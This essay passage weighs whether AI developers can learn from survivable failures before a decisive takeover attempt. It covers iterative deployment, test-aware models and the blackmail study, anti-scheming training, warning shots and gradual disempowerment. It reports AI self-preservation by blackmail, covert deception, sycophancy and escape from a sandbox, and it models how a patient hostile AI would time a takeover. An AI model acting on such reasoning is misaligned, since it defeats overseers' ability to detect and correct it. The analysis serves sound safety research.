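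Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world. They could spread power widely and keep improving their defences. But a company facing superhuman AI hackers will probably need superhuman AI to protect its computers, and an army facing AI weapons will want its own. All these AI systems might be able to take over together even if none could do so alone.

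Preventing AI agents from communicating would make it harder for them to plan together, but they might not need a joint plan. A war or natural disaster could give many agents a chance to rebel at the same time, or one agent's rebellion could encourage others to join. Copies of the same model would also tend to share faults, so a single cause could make many of them fail at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

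Yudkowsky argues that any arrangement in which AI systems police each other would itself have to work the first time. That is true of the critical try. But making the world harder to conquer would delay that try until AI systems were stronger, and developers could use the extra time to learn from failures they survived. They might not know when the time had run out, because nothing has to happen on the day a system first becomes able to take over.

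### Learning by releasing

OpenAI's strategy of *iterative deployment*, releasing gradually stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each, relies heavily on failures being survivable. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it needed to deploy less powerful versions and learn from them to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most things people can.)

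In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and had held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly to practise caution. It later came to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the company argued, developers can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, and people have time to adapt.

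In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything. The company's tests had not caught the problem, although some testers had sensed that something was wrong. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that flattery was still a problem in August, months after reports that chatbots had fed some users' delusions. OpenAI had been able to correct one bad update, but nobody had found a way to stop chatbots from flattering users in general.

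In the book review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) defends a similar approach to safety research, in which developers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and the first ones too strong to stop. If capability rises smoothly, methods that work on one generation may need only small changes for the next.

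Iterative deployment teaches developers about AI, but each release gives AI systems more to do. By the time a model is capable of taking over, companies may have connected it to their computers, factories and research. These releases could also bring the critical try closer.

### How fast would the effects arrive?

The time available for learning depends on how fast stronger AI changes the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organisations will determine the speed of that change. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however fast an AI system designs it. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence will remove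 such obstacles.

Slow adoption gives people time to discover mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own checks but much worse in hospitals. Because the tool only gave advice, doctors could discover that the lessons of testing had not carried over.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected. Wildavsky also favoured resilience, but against a one-shot risk it helps only if it keeps a failure small enough to survive. Better security at banks, power stations and biological laboratories would do this whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI system. It would also help to prevent the unilateral advantage that Carlsmith describes.

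The argument about bottlenecks is strongest where AI needs someone's permission. A hospital can take years to decide whether to use a model, but in 2026 Anthropic's models entered the systems of companies that had not made any such decision.

### Do weak and strong systems fail for the same reasons?

Most of this dispute depends on whether the failures that developers can study have the same causes as the one they cannot survive. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose developers reach superintelligence in ten steps, and at each step there is a 20% chance that their safety methods stop working. They can survive a failure in the first seven steps but not in the last three. They would probably see one or two failures early on and correct them. If they learned nothing general from this, their chance of getting through the last three steps would be

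0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

If the early failures taught them enough to reduce the risk to 5% a step, their chance would be 86%. But if strong systems fail for new reasons and the old methods break down 80% of the time, their chance would be less than 1%, however well they had done in the first seven steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect new causes. A weak system that reasons correctly will recognize that it cannot win, so it has a motive to behave well whatever its goals are. That motive disappears once it can win, so its behaviour could change suddenly even if its capability grows smoothly.

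Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hostile system values a successful takeover at 100 and being caught at 0, and values waiting at *W*. It will try as soon as its chance of success *p* satisfies

100 × *p* > *W*.

If it expects its developers to replace it soon, waiting may be worth only 20. It will then try once its chance of success is just over 20%, and will most likely fail visibly. If waiting is worth 90, it will hold off until its chance is about 90%, so its first attempt will probably succeed. Developers are therefore much less likely to get a warning from a patient system than from an impatient one.

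Optimists doubt that a model could hide its intentions so well, because models make mistakes at every other task and would probably make them at deception too. Suppose one model in ten is secretly hostile, and a hostile model has a 1% chance of revealing this in each test. It would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so a model that passed them all would have about a 0.5% chance of being hostile. But if hostile models never revealed themselves, that chance would stay at 10% however many tests a model passed.

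Today's models misbehave in ways that people can detect. Those that broke into outside systems in 2026 acted recklessly rather than patiently, and left a written record of their reasoning. This is reassuring about present systems, and some evidence that their immediate successors will also make visible mistakes. Developers then have to fix the causes of those mistakes, because training away only the faults they can see would leave the models whose faults are hardest to find.

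### Models that recognise tests

Researchers can already measure a milder version of the problem, because models often behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. What a model writes may not show what it believes, so the difference does not prove that the belief changed the behaviour.

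*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, examined the effect of training models not to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly doing poor work. After the training, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were probably in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models acted covertly less often if they were more aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

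These results show that a developer can't assume a failure rate measured in a test will hold outside it, though they don't show that models are hiding a plan. OpenAI's simulations of ordinary conversations, which models seldom recognise as tests, reduce this problem for everyday behaviour. OpenAI can also compare its forecasts with what happens after release. It could not make that comparison for a takeover, and no simulation can safely give a model a real chance to take over.

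### AI systems as safety researchers

Even people who consider alignment very hard may hope that AI systems will do much of the work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how this might happen. People first align a system roughly as capable as themselves. That system builds a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, and the successor does the same. Each system has to solve a problem only a little harder than the last, and large numbers of them could do more research in a few months than the field has done so far.

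*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is more doubtful. It expects AI to do a growing share of safety research, but it does not expect one brilliant idea to solve the problem. It also does not expect a clear gap between the arrival of AI systems that are expert researchers and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. If so, the AI systems would be doing safety research while companies were already using the agents that the research was meant to make safe.

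Two studies from August 2026 show where such help already works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

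This is very fast trial and error. The agents could try a method, see its score and try another, and a bad idea wasted only some computing time. They would have no such score to improve when trying to prevent a takeover by a system that behaves perfectly until it can win.

Judging ideas without such feedback seems to be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with human experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that another human would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the best model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, and two scored near chance and one scored below it.

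The test is limited because its correct answers are experts' opinions, and nobody knows which of the proposals would keep a superintelligence under control. In March and colleagues' terms, it measures how reliable a judgement is, not whether it is valid. Christiano expects people to be able to check AI systems' research, because in most fields checking an idea is much easier than having it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones. An estimated human agreement of 77% is consistent with both views.

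### Would people act on a warning shot?

A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments respond more easily to a failure than to a forecast, so an incident could make rules that nobody would consider today politically possible. Ozone policy followed this pattern when the hole over Antarctica appeared.

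The dispute about patient systems also affects whether we should expect a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system that strong would not make a clumsy attempt. Any warning would come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people, and that the world urgently needed stronger AI to defend itself.

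A reader discussing *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* recalls the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Someone who already fears AI sees a warning in an incident that someone else considers a fixable bug. People disagree about near misses in the same way.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions for a useful warning. It should come early enough, be sudden and surprising, and make a strong impression. People should blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone should have a suitable policy ready. The post applies most of these conditions to several possible disasters.

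- **A pandemic** would certainly make an impression, but people might never find out whether AI had helped to cause it. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. Governments would also want AI to help them find treatments.
- **An attack on essential services** might be easier to trace. In 2021 criminals caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States by attacking the billing systems of a pipeline company. This made a far stronger impression than an attack in 2015 that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. AI companies would probably respond by offering AI for defence.
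- **Armed robots** frighten people in films. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and there was no worldwide outcry. Each step had been only slightly more alarming than the last.

People who already want to halt the development of superintelligence wrote the post, and its grades are their own judgement. But the history of the space shuttle, where engineers got used to foam breaking off and seals being damaged, gives good support to their worry about gradual change. The public could likewise learn to ignore small AI incidents after a series of them.

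A strong response to a warning can also be the wrong one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the example of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Less than a year later, the US Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Americans took the warning seriously and acted fast, but they responded by entering a race. Governments that saw a rival's AI do something frightening might also start racing.

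The incidents of 2026 were a modest test of these ideas. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggested that catching a model clearly subverting security measures to escape would be an adequate warning. In July OpenAI's models did get out of a closed environment, but OpenAI had told them to practise hacking, so observers could dispute what the incident meant. By October Archer and Suhendra (2026) had published the essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, though they still thought AI systems posed risks. Officials tightened reporting and companies changed their tests, but these steps fell far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

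Kraus was right to doubt that society would do nothing. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, goes into wide use without real safety testing or meaningful regulation. In reality, California and the European Union had laws on reporting serious incidents by late 2026.

Even a well-understood warning takes time to act on. The nuclear industry took nine months to set up its own inspectorate after Three Mile Island, and governments took more than two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the ozone hole. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* raises this worry about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to start with transparency laws and use what they reveal to write stricter ones. Amodei also thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, which would leave little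 time for the second step. A few extra years may matter a great deal. One commenter on *The problem*, an essay arguing that AI is extremely dangerous, guessed that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

### When the damage builds up slowly

An AI catastrophe might also happen gradually, with no single decisive event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system attempting a takeover. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need them as employees and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even when those in power don't care about them. That influence could shrink if AI does most of the work. States that get most of their revenue from oil rather than taxes already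 have less reason to listen to their citizens.

People would have plenty of feedback while this was happening. They could see wages fall, or notice that officials no longer understood the decisions they signed. But each correction would be harder to make than the last. A company that went back to human staff would lose business to competitors that did not, and voters who wanted a different policy would have less to bargain with each year. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe the same pattern with antibiotics.

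Suppose that each year a ministry hands AI 10% of the decisions that people still make. No single year would look alarming, and the ministry could easily reverse the first few steps. People would make 35% of the decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty. The forecast is uncertain, because governments could decide to keep human staff in certain jobs and would have many years to do so. But a ministry that changed its mind in the twentieth year would need officials who knew how to do the work, and most of them would have retired. The Polar Inuit had a similar problem when they remembered kayaks but could no longer build them.
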